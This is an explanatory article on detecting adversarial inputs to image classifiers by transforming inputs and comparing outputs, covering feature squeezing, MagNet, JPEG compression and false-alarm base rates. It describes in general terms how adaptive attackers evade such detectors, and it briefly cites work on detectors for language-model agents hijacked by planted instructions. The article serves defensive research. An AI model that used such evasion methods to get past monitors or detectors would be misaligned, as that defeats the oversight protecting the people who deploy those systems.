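# Detecting Adversarial Inputs by Transforming the Input and Comparing the Outputs

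## Adversarial inputs and the idea of checking a prediction by changing the input (2013 to 2016)

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, an altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly now gives a wrong label, often assigning it a high probability. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after producing such a picture from every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Researchers have since found adversarial examples for speech recognisers, text classifiers, language models and models that forecast time series.

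One family of defences transforms the input and leaves the model unchanged, unlike defences that retrain it. The defender blurs or compresses an image, for example, then runs the model on both versions and compares the outputs. An ordinary photograph of a dog should still get the label "dog" after a light blur. If an attacker has tuned the pixels so that the model outputs "ostrich", the blur may well disrupt the tuning and change the label, which the defender treats as a sign of an attack.

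### Definitions

Write f(x) for the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its classes on input x, and C(x) for the class with the highest probability. Suppose that C(x) = y and that y is correct. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, which means an input x′ with

C(x′) ≠ y and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε.

A targeted attacker wants one particular wrong label t:

C(x′) = t and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε, where t ≠ y.

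Here Δ is a distance between two inputs, ε is the limit on that distance, and x′ − x is the perturbation. Without a limit, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, since the attacker could swap in a picture of something else.

Most work measures the change to an image with one of three distances. L0 counts the pixels that differ, however large the differences. L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels change a little. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so an L∞ limit of 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 levels. All three approximate what a person would notice, but Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of them measures human perception perfectly. The choice of distance matters to a defender because a filter that removes the few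 glaring dots left by an L0 attack may do little about the faint changes an L∞ attack makes across the whole picture.

A threat model also has to state what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. This limits the black-box attacker less than one might expect, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. Szegedy and colleagues trained six models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested each on adversarial examples made for the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. A black-box attacker can therefore train a substitute model, attack it, and send the results to the real target. The threat model also has to cover what the attacker knows about the defence. A static attacker takes no account of any detector, while an adaptive attacker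 designs the input to fool both the model and the detector.

### How attackers find the perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues ran a slow numerical optimisation on each picture to search for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a much faster method, based on an explanation of why the attack works. If a model takes a weighted sum of n input values and the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. No value moves by more than ε, but the shift grows with n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007 the sum shifts by about 10.5. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the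 same method to work.

Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)),

where J is the loss that training minimises and ∇ₓ J gives the direction in which each pixel raises that loss. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, this was enough to turn one network's "panda" into "gibbon".

Later attacks use more computation. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small FGSM steps and clips the result after each one to keep it within ε of the original. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) adopted a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that is essentially BIM started from random points within that distance. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed ε. It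 minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that falls to zero once the model outputs the target label. The resulting perturbations are very small, but finding them takes thousands of optimisation steps.

Adversarial perturbations do much more damage than random noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to digits whose pixels range from 0 to 1, the digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random changes mostly cancel because they push a weighted sum up about as often as down. An adversarial perturbation depends on thousands of tiny changes all lining up with the model's gradient, so a defender might plausibly disrupt that alignment while keeping the image recognizable.

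### Robust classification, purification and detection

Robust classification means training a model that gives the right label to x and to everything within the limit around it. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two nested parts,

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, S for the set of permitted perturbations, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The attacker picks the worst δ, and training picks the θ that makes the worst case as mild as possible. If the inner maximum really is small, no permitted perturbation works, and that is a guarantee. It did not come cheaply in 2017. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept over 89% accuracy on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

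Purification keeps the original model f and cleans the input. The defender applies a transformation T and takes f(T(x)) as the answer. Detection may use the same T, but only to decide whether to trust f(x). A weaker transformation can therefore be enough for detection. If a blur changes a wrong "ostrich" label to a wrong "goose" label, purification has failed, but a detector can still flag the input because the label changed. A flagged input gets no answer, so detection helps only when the system has a sensible fallback. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the example of an autonomous drone that returns to base.

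Mądry and colleagues objected that work on detectors, including feature squeezing, did not make clear what it guaranteed, because nobody can be sure that a given attack has found the worst case. The objection seems right, since a detection rate measures performance against the attacks in the test set and can be a poor guide to performance against a new one.

### The consistency test

In its general form the detector computes a consistency score

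s(x) = D(f(x), f(T(x)))

and flags x when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. D measures how far apart two outputs are. To set τ, the defender scores a collection of benign inputs and takes a quantile. For a false positive rate of 5%, τ is the value that only 5% of the benign scores exceed. This needs no adversarial examples, so the defender does not have to guess the attack in advance. A second model's output can take the place of f(T(x)), and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

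D can be a crude check of whether the label changed. Xu and colleagues used the L1 distance, which is the sum over all classes of the absolute difference in probability. It runs from 0 for identical outputs to 2 for outputs that put all their probability on different classes. In one example from *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016), the classifier assigned a picture a probability of 0.99 for "agama", a kind of lizard. After an FGSM perturbation of one brightness level, it assigned 0.93 to "rock crab" and 0.00006 to "agama". JPEG compression of the attacked picture brought "agama" back to 0.96. The L1 distance between the outputs before and after compression is at least 1.85, close to the maximum.

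Because the quantile is an estimate, the false positive rate on new data will differ somewhat from the one the defender chose. *PASA* (2024), which proposes a detector, therefore reports the false positive rates that thresholds chosen for 1%, 5% and 10% produced on separate test images.

Xu and colleagues say the transformation must reverse the effect of the perturbation on adversarial inputs and leave the model's outputs on legitimate inputs largely unchanged. These requirements conflict because a heavier blur removes more of the perturbation but also more detail from the image.

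To be secure, a detector must also use a test that an attacker can't pass on purpose. Someone who knows T, D and τ can add s(x′) ≤ τ to the constraints of the search and look for an input that the model gets wrong both before and after the transformation. A detector that catches every adversarial example in a fixed collection can still fail against such an attacker. Defensive distillation, a different kind of defence, had already shown a similar weakness. It retrains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier one, and it had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks that succeeded on 100% of images.

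### What photographs and JPEG files did to early attacks

Kurakin and colleagues wanted to show that adversarial examples survive outside the computer, and their evidence that many do not survive is something of a by-product. They printed clean and adversarial pictures from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the pictures out automatically and ran the classifier again. They then computed a "destruction rate". Among pictures that the model had labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, this is the share that the model labelled correctly once more after the photograph. On randomly chosen pictures, with ε in brightness levels, the rates were:

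| Attack | ε = 16 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |
| BIM | 40.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 71.7% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 72.2% | 86.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |

Each cell is based on about a hundred pictures or fewer, so small differences mean little, but the crudest attack, FGSM, clearly survived best. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks rely on subtler adjustments, which a camera easily ruins. Consistent with this, they ran a second experiment using only pictures for which the attack had produced a wrong label with a probability of at least 0.8. The FGSM pictures in this group were sturdier, as one would expect, but photographing undid even more of the iterative ones than in the first experiment (60.0% instead of 40.4% for BIM at ε = 16).

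The same experiment gives a rough idea of how often clean pictures would cause false alarms. The model labelled every clean picture in the second experiment correctly before printing. After the pictures were printed and photographed, its accuracy was between 77.1% and 96.0%, depending on the batch. A detector that used printing and photographing as its transformation and compared labels would therefore have raised a false alarm on 4% to 23% of clean pictures.

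Kurakin and colleagues also tested transformations that a computer can apply directly, at ε = 16. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of FGSM and BIM examples and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely class. Blur, noise and JPEG compression worked far better against the iterative attacks, sometimes undoing 80% to 90% of the examples, though no transformation undid all of them. FGSM examples were again harder to undo, and Xu and colleagues read these results as showing that even very heavy JPEG compression, at quality 10 out of 100, undid at most 30% of FGSM examples.

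Dziugaite and colleagues fixed the compression at quality 75 and varied the strength of the attack. Their classifier got 58% of clean ImageNet pictures right. FGSM at ε = 1 reduced this to 23%, and compressing the attacked pictures raised it to 48%. Compression helped less against stronger attacks, raising accuracy from 11% to 26% at ε = 5 and from 9% to 17% at ε = 10, although even these perturbations were barely visible to an untrained eye.

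Compression helps, but the reason is less clear. Dziugaite and colleagues hypothesised that natural pictures occupy a small region of the space of all possible pixel arrays, that adversarial perturbations move pictures outside it, and that JPEG compression projects them back towards it. As a control, they took the exact changes that compression made to each attacked picture, shuffled them across the pixels, and added the shuffled version instead. Accuracy at ε = 1 fell to 7%, from 23% with no treatment. The amount of change therefore cannot explain the recovery, and its arrangement matters. They still concluded that they did not understand the effect. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes most of the gain to the suppression of high-frequency content, meaning fine pixel-to-pixel variation. This is consistent with the projection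 explanation but does not prove it.

On clean pictures, JPEG compression slightly lowered the probability of the top label on average, and lowered it least where it was already high. A JPEG-based detector would therefore probably raise most of its false alarms on pictures whose top label had a low probability before compression.

All these attackers were static, meaning that they did not account for the transformation. Kurakin and colleagues did not design their pictures to withstand the camera, and said that an attacker who modelled the camera should do better. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) supports their prediction. Printing disrupted ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations of at most 16 brightness levels, and the classifier recovered. Versions of the same attacks that allowed for the printing reduced accuracy to zero in many cases. Much of the fragility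 that looked useful in 2016 was therefore due to attackers ignoring the transformation.

### Counting errors when attacks are rare

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that a detector flags, and the miss rate is the share that it accepts. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold τ reduces misses and adds false positives. *Trust but Verify* (2019) treats the two mistakes as equally serious and looks for a threshold that balances them. In one set of results, four versions of its detector missed 4% to 24% of adversarial inputs and flagged 2% to 17% of benign ones.

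Researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold τ by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every value of τ. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), and the area under it is the ROC-AUC. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

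These figures don't depend on how common attacks are, but the frequency of attacks matters a great deal in practice. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Axelsson (2000) gave the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people vastly outnumber sick people.

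The same calculation applies to adversarial inputs. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is

π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR),

where π is the share of inputs that are attacks, TPR the detection rate and FPR the false positive rate. Take a service that receives 1,000,000 inputs, 100 of them adversarial, and a detector with 85% detection and 5% false positives, which is roughly what Xu and colleagues aimed for and got on colour photographs. It flags 85 attacks. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 benign inputs, which is 49,995. That makes about 588 false alarms for every true one and a precision of 0.17%. Catching all 100 attacks would raise precision only to 0.2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0085%, or one benign input in nearly 12,000.

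Test sets rarely contain so few attacks. Xu and colleagues used equal numbers of benign and adversarial pictures, but they knew about the problem and therefore chose their threshold by its false positive rate. More recently, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors for language-model agents hijacked by planted instructions. Attacks or anomalies still made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors had a ROC-AUC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of sessions, a far higher rate than one in 10,000, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one.

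The harm from false positives depends on what happens when an input is flagged. A 5% false positive rate may be acceptable if flagged inputs only go to a slower, more careful model. But if each alarm sends a drone back to base, the drone would be recalled for one benign picture in twenty. Xu and colleagues also point out that an attacker's failed attempts may trigger the detector, so an operator can sometimes identify the client before any attack succeeds.

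## Feature squeezing and other image filters (2017 to 2020)

Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the best-known detector built on the consistency test. Its transformations are standard image filters, so the defender doesn't need to train anything. Other researchers soon tried filters learned from data, filters that adapt to each image, and rotations.

The detection rates below are historical results against static attackers with full access to the classifier. Adaptive attackers later did far better against both feature squeezing and its closest rival, MagNet.

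### Three ways to simplify a picture

Xu and colleagues started from the observation that picture files hold more detail than recognition requires. A grey pixel usually has 256 possible values, but people can easily read digits in pure black and white. The extra values give an attacker more ways to alter a picture. A squeezer removes some of these options by mapping many slightly different pictures onto the same simplified one.

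Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel to a coarser scale. For a pixel value v between 0 and 1 and a target of i bits, the new value is

round(v · (2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1).

At 3 bits the multiplier is 7. Suppose an attacker raises a pixel from 0.45 to 0.48. The products are 3.15 and 3.36, which both round to 3, so both versions of the pixel become 3/7, or about 0.43, and the change disappears. But if the attacker raises a pixel from 0.49 to 0.52, the products are 3.43 and 3.64, which round to 3 and 4. The pixel becomes 0.43 without the attack and 0.57 with it, so rounding increases the difference from 0.03 to 0.14.

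If pixel values are spread evenly and rounded to 3 bits, a change of 0.03 crosses a rounding boundary about one time in five, and rounding then makes it nearly five times larger, so the average change stays the same. Rounding should therefore help most when pixels sit far from the boundaries, as they do in MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white. With 1 bit the only boundary is at 0.5, and a perturbation of 0.3 can't flip any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Rounding to 1 bit does more damage to colour photographs, leaving only eight colours out of nearly 17 million, though at 4 bits per colour channel they still look much like the originals.

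Median smoothing slides a small window across the picture and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. For example, an attacker might raise one pixel in a 2×2 window to full brightness, giving the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The two middle values are 0.2 and 0.3, and Xu and colleagues take the larger, so the pixel becomes 0.3, whereas an average would give 0.425. The median does not depend on how extreme an outlier is, so median smoothing is good at removing isolated bright or dark dots while keeping the edges of objects.

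Non-local means replaces each small patch with a weighted average of similar patches from a larger search area, instead of averaging adjacent pixels. Noise that differs from patch to patch tends to cancel, while the shared pattern remains. Xu and colleagues label each version by its search area, patch size and filter strength, so "13-3-2" means a 13×13-pixel search area, 3×3-pixel patches and a strength of 2. They left this filter out for MNIST because handwritten digits offer few similar patches.

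### From outputs to an alarm

The score is the L1 distance between the outputs before and after squeezing. Suppose the classifier assigns a picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and assigns the squeezed copy 0.2 and 0.8. The score is

|0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8| = 1.4.

The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.1402, so the detector flags this picture. A shift from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7) also changes the label, but it scores only 0.8 and passes.

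Since the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, the detector applies several squeezers and keeps the largest score:

s(x) = max( ‖f(x) − f(T₁(x))‖₁, ‖f(x) − f(T₂(x))‖₁, … ).

Xu and colleagues set the threshold to allow at most 5% false positives. Taking the maximum raises that threshold, because on a clean image it picks out whichever filter does the most damage. On CIFAR-10, 5-bit rounding alone needed a threshold of only 0.3301, while the 2×2 median filter needed 1.1296. The joint threshold of 1.1402 is thus almost entirely due to the median filter, and rounding can flag an input only when it shifts the output by far more than it normally would. Xu and colleagues expected a separate threshold for each squeezer to work better, but left that for future work.

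Using the classifier's output on the squeezed image as the answer would be riskier than comparing it with the output on the original. Against the 1-bit filter, an attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. A person would see a plain grey square, but the filter would turn it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker had chosen. The comparison detects this attack as long as the classifier's outputs for the grey square and the hidden picture differ.

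### Results against eleven attacks

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with classifiers that got 99.43%, 94.84% and 68.36% of clean pictures right. Three of the attacks, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, were untargeted. DeepFool repeatedly treats the boundary between two classes as flat and takes the shortest step across it. The four targeted methods were the L0, L2 and L∞ versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which makes large changes to the few pixels that most affect the target label. Each targeted method ran once with the next class in the list as its target and once with the class the model rated least likely. Xu and colleagues applied each of the resulting eleven attacks to 100 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. They excluded DeepFool on MNIST because it produced unrecognizable digits,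 and JSMA on ImageNet because the computer ran out of memory.

Half of the pictures served to set the threshold and the other half to test it. The best combinations gave these results, counting only adversarial examples that had fooled the classifier:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 1-bit | 5-bit | 5-bit |
| Median filter | 2×2 | 2×2 | 2×2 |
| Non-local means | none | 13-3-2 | 11-3-4 |
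| Threshold | 0.0029 | 1.1402 | 1.2128 |
| Detection rate | 98.15% | 84.53% | 85.94% |
| False positive rate | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.994 | 0.957 | 0.942 |

On MNIST, squeezing moved the output for about 95% of clean digits by less than 0.003, so the detector could use a low threshold and treat almost any disagreement as suspicious. On the colour images, the outputs for some clean inputs shifted by more than half of the maximum possible distance. The ImageNet detector far exceeded its 5% target for false positives. Adversarial examples that had failed to fool the classifier triggered the detector 20% to 25% of the time.

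Detection also depends on the quality of the classifier. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used only the 2×2 median filter and a weaker CIFAR-10 classifier, which classified 78.3% of clean pictures correctly. They chose the threshold for the best overall accuracy and detected 95.27% of the attacks, but also flagged 20.27% of clean pictures. They attributed these false positives to the classifier, whose outputs on many clean pictures were already unstable. On MNIST, the same filter detected 99.3% of the attacks and flagged 1.73% of clean pictures.

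### Which filter works on which attack

The overall rates combine results that differ widely. The next table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 for the three squeezers separately and together. Where there are two figures, the first is for attacks aimed at the next class and the second is for attacks aimed at the least likely class. Each figure is based on only about 50 images.

| Attack | 5-bit rounding | 2×2 median | Non-local means | All three |
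|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| BIM | 5.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepFool | 50.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 37.7%, 63.6% | 98.1%, 100% | 84.9%, 97.7% | 98.1%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 80.9%, 87.8% | 97.9%, 100% | 91.5%, 93.9% | 100%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 9.6%, 1.8% | 98.1%, 100% | 7.7%, 5.4% | 98.1%, 100% |
| JSMA | 4.1%, 3.8% | 83.7%, 88.5% | 28.6%, 17.3% | 83.7%, 88.5% |
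| Overall | 30.9% | 83.6% | 49.0% | 84.5% |

Rounding can undo a change of one or two brightness levels but not a change from black to white, so it does badly against the two L0 attacks, which scatter a few extreme pixels across the picture. A median filter removes that kind of noise. On MNIST, 1-bit rounding detected at least 97.9% of the examples from every L2 and L∞ attack but only about 56% of the Carlini-Wagner L0 examples. Adding a median filter raised the L0 detection rates above 91%. On CIFAR-10, however, the median filter alone detected 83.6% overall, and the other two squeezers together added less than one percentage point.

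Those L0 examples on MNIST also show how much easier it is to detect adversarial inputs than to purify them. Rounding pixel values to 1 bit did not restore the correct label for any of them, but it changed the model's output enough to flag more than half.

The joint detector did worst on FGSM, the oldest and crudest attack in the test, catching 20.8% of its examples on CIFAR-10 and 43.4% on ImageNet. It caught 55.0% and 64.4% of BIM examples. This fits what Kurakin and colleagues had found with printed photographs, where FGSM perturbations also survived best. A Carlini-Wagner attack keeps its perturbation so small that the altered image tends to land just past the boundary between two classes. Xu and colleagues concluded that the small size of these perturbations, which makes them hard to see, also makes them easy to undo.

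They suspected that FGSM and BIM escape detection because their perturbations are larger. That is plausible for FGSM, but their measurements don't support it for BIM. On CIFAR-10 the BIM perturbations were smaller than the Carlini-Wagner L∞ ones, both in the largest change to a pixel (0.008 against 0.012 to 0.014) and in Euclidean distance (0.368 against 0.446 to 0.527), yet the detector still missed 45% of them. The choice of wrong label may also matter. On both colour datasets the three untargeted attacks had the three lowest detection rates. An untargeted attack can succeed with a label that the classifier already rates as fairly likely, and a light blur may not restore the correct one.

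Squeezing can also be combined with defences that retrain the model. A network trained on MNIST with the method of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 0.3 classified 14.84% of digits correctly when attacked at ε = 0.4. Rounding each pixel to 1 bit first raised this to 94.21%, again with an attacker who ignored the rounding.

### MagNet: learning the filter from clean pictures

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) replaced the hand-picked filters with an autoencoder trained only on clean pictures. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted internal representation. Their reasoning resembles Dziugaite and colleagues' explanation for JPEG compression, except that the autoencoder learns the region where natural pictures lie, called a manifold. It should copy a clean picture almost exactly and pull an adversarial one back towards the manifold.

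MagNet uses the autoencoder in three ways. One type of detector measures the reconstruction error, ‖x − ae(x)‖, where ae(x) is the autoencoder's output, and flags pictures with a large error without using the classifier. The other type tests consistency by comparing f(x) with f(ae(x)), and can flag a picture whose pixels have barely changed. If no detector flags the picture, MagNet purifies it by replacing it with ae(x), which it then classifies. Meng and Chen call this last component the reformer.

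The consistency test uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the two outputs disagree. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of each output's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the average of the two outputs. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)), which is zero when P and Q are identical.

A confident classifier may put nearly all its probability on one class both before and after the autoencoder, even if its raw scores have changed a great deal. Meng and Chen therefore divided the raw scores by a "temperature" T before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the raw scores for two classes go from (20, 0) to (10, 0). At T = 1, the first class gets a probability above 0.9999 both times, so the detector measures almost no change. At T = 10, the first class's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Low temperatures worked better on attacks that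 produced a wrong label with low confidence, and high temperatures worked better when the confidence was high. The CIFAR-10 version therefore has two such detectors, at T = 10 and T = 40.

Meng and Chen counted a defence as successful if it either flagged an attacked picture or classified it correctly. On MNIST, MagNet succeeded on more than 99% of adversarial examples from nine of ten attacks, and on 92.0% from the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack. On CIFAR-10 its success rate ranged from 76.3% to 100%, depending on the attack. Some of these rates overstate the strength of the defence because a few of the attacks were weak. The weakest FGSM attack on MNIST left the undefended classifier with 96.8% accuracy. The Carlini-Wagner attacks are a better test because they reduced the undefended classifiers' accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, MagNet succeeded on 93.7% of the L2 examples, 83.0% of the L∞ examples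 and 77.5% of the L0 examples. MagNet reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

The detectors and the reformer are complementary. When Meng and Chen set the Carlini-Wagner attack to produce more confident wrong labels, the perturbations grew, so the reformer corrected fewer of them but the detectors flagged more. The defense's success rate dipped at intermediate confidence levels, where a perturbation could be too large to correct but too small to flag, though it stayed above 80% on CIFAR-10.

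An attacker who knows nothing about the defence can still do much better by choosing a different distance. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) used the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Their examples easily got past MagNet on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although they had made them against the undefended classifier. MagNet's original results covered L0, L2 and L∞ attacks but did not extend to L1. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reports a success rate above 99% for attackers who know the defence.

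Xu and colleagues compared MagNet's detectors with feature squeezing on the same attacks, after adjusting their own thresholds to match MagNet's false positive rates:

| Dataset | False positive rate | Feature squeezing | MagNet detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.88% | 50.46% |

MagNet does clearly better on digits but worse on colour pictures. A learned model of clean pictures is probably easier to get right for digits, which vary much less. The comparison leaves out MagNet's reformer, so it understates what the full MagNet can do. It also comes from the developers of one of the two systems.

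It also shows how much feature squeezing's detection rate depended on the false positive rate allowed. On CIFAR-10, cutting the false positive rate from 4.93% to 1.28% reduced detection from 84.53% to 61.88%. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among a million inputs, even the stricter detector would raise about 207 false alarms for every attack it detected.

### Training the filter on the classifier's outputs

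Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, argued that MagNet trains its autoencoder for the wrong task. An autoencoder that minimises pixel error learns to copy its input faithfully, and a faithful copy of an attacked picture includes the perturbation. They kept the classifier M fixed and trained the autoencoder's parameters θ to preserve the classifier's output:

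min over θ of D_KL( M(x) ‖ M(AE_θ(x)) ).

This objective does not require the reconstruction to resemble the picture. On CIFAR-10 the reconstructions look like noise to a person, but the classifier assigns them nearly the right probabilities. Vacanti and Van Looveren reasoned that a perturbation tuned to the area around x has no special effect on a reconstruction so far from x. The same divergence then serves as the consistency score. Training needs no adversarial examples or labels.

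They tested the idea on ResNet-56, a classifier with 93.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A Carlini-Wagner attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Classifying the autoencoder's reconstructions brought accuracy back to 80.48% when they trained the autoencoder with the new objective, but only to 16.50% when they trained it on pixel error. The detector's ROC-AUC was 0.930 against Carlini-Wagner and 0.888 against SLIDE, an attack that limits the L1 distance. On MNIST, both training objectives worked almost equally well.

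The large gap on ResNet-56 may have a simpler explanation than surviving perturbations. The pixel-error autoencoder compresses each picture to 40 numbers, so its reconstructions may have been too blurred for ResNet-56 to recognise, whether or not the picture had been attacked. The autoencoder scored between 16.15% and 16.59% against every attack tested, strong or weak. If perturbations were getting through, the score should vary with the attack. Training on the classifier's outputs would also fix the blurring problem, so the experiment supports the new objective more strongly than it supports the argument behind it.

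The 80% figure also applies only if the system reconstructs every attacked picture, but in use it reconstructs only the pictures it flags. In Alibi Detect's *Adversarial AE detection and correction on CIFAR-10*, a worked example for the open-source version of the detector, the threshold is the score that 5% of clean pictures exceed. On a mixture of 1,600 clean and 400 attacked pictures, the detector raised accuracy from 73.80% to 82.05%. That is a net gain of 165 correct answers, roughly half of the 320 or so expected from correcting 80% of the attacked pictures.

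The score also responds to ordinary image damage. Vacanti and Van Looveren ran the detector on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, blur and changes in brightness. Pictures that the classifier now got wrong scored on average 2.9 to 5.9 times as high as those whose label had not changed. This helps with monitoring a classifier, but an alarm alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause is an attack or ordinary damage, such as blur from a dirty lens.

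### Adjusting the filter to the picture

One level of rounding can't suit both digits and photographs. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, found that reducing pixels to two brightness levels worked best on MNIST, but on ImageNet it made more than four in ten alarms false. Six levels worked best there. They therefore let the picture's entropy decide. If pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i, the entropy is

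H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is 0 for a blank picture and 8 when all 256 levels are equally common. Below an entropy of 4, the filter rounds to two levels, and between 4 and 5 it rounds to four. Above 5 it rounds to six levels and also computes a smoothed version, averaging over a cross-shaped window 7 pixels wide. It then keeps, for each pixel, whichever of the rounded and smoothed values is closer to the original. The detector flags the picture if the label changes, so there is no threshold on the score.

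Liang and colleagues reported detecting 95.00% of 21,673 adversarial examples with 2.13% false positives. About four fifths of those examples were handwritten digits, and the rates were worse on photographs. Their counts work out to about 91% detection and 6.9% false positives on ImageNet, compared with 96% and 1.0% on MNIST. The ImageNet rates are closer to those of feature squeezing than the overall rates are.

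Liang and colleagues' detector caught 78.9% of FGSM examples on photographs at ε = 2/255, while feature squeezing had caught 43.4% at about the same strength. The two tests used different classifiers and photographs, and Liang and colleagues had tuned their filter on FGSM examples, so some advantage on that attack is to be expected. The detector also did well on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks, which they had not used for tuning. They left out L0 attacks because they thought a filter strong enough to remove a few extreme pixels would also damage the content of the picture. The median filter's results in feature squeezing suggest that they were too pessimistic.

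They also criticised feature squeezing for needing adversarial examples to set its threshold. That was true of its early experiments, but Xu and colleagues later set it using only clean images.

### Rotating and shifting the picture

A small rotation or shift also disrupts the perturbation while leaving the picture's details intact. It works because an attacker tunes each pixel to the weights that the classifier applies at that position, and moving the picture misaligns the perturbation with those weights. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Image Transformation*, Tian, Yang and Cai (2018) shifted each picture by up to two pixels in one of four directions, which gives nine positions including the original. They combined these with five rotation angles, up to 30 degrees for MNIST and 50 degrees for CIFAR-10, to make 45 versions of each picture.

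Tian and colleagues trained a small neural network to separate clean from adversarial pictures, instead of computing a distance. Its input was the classifier's ten raw class scores for each version of a picture, 450 numbers in all. It detected nearly 99% of Carlini-Wagner examples from attackers unaware of the detector. Networks trained on low-confidence attacks also recognised high-confidence ones. But this detector has to learn from adversarial examples, so it loses one of the main attractions of the consistency test, and the 99% rate was measured on the same kind of attack used in training. Tian and colleagues also excluded from the training data clean pictures that the classifier got wrong, which are a likely source of false alarms.

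Much smaller movements can work too, though less reliably. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) describes a test that rotates pictures by as little as half a degree and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. In the paper's rotation experiment, the test correctly classified 79.3% of adversarial pictures and 97% of clean ones. At some angles, confidence changed no more on adversarial pictures than on clean ones.

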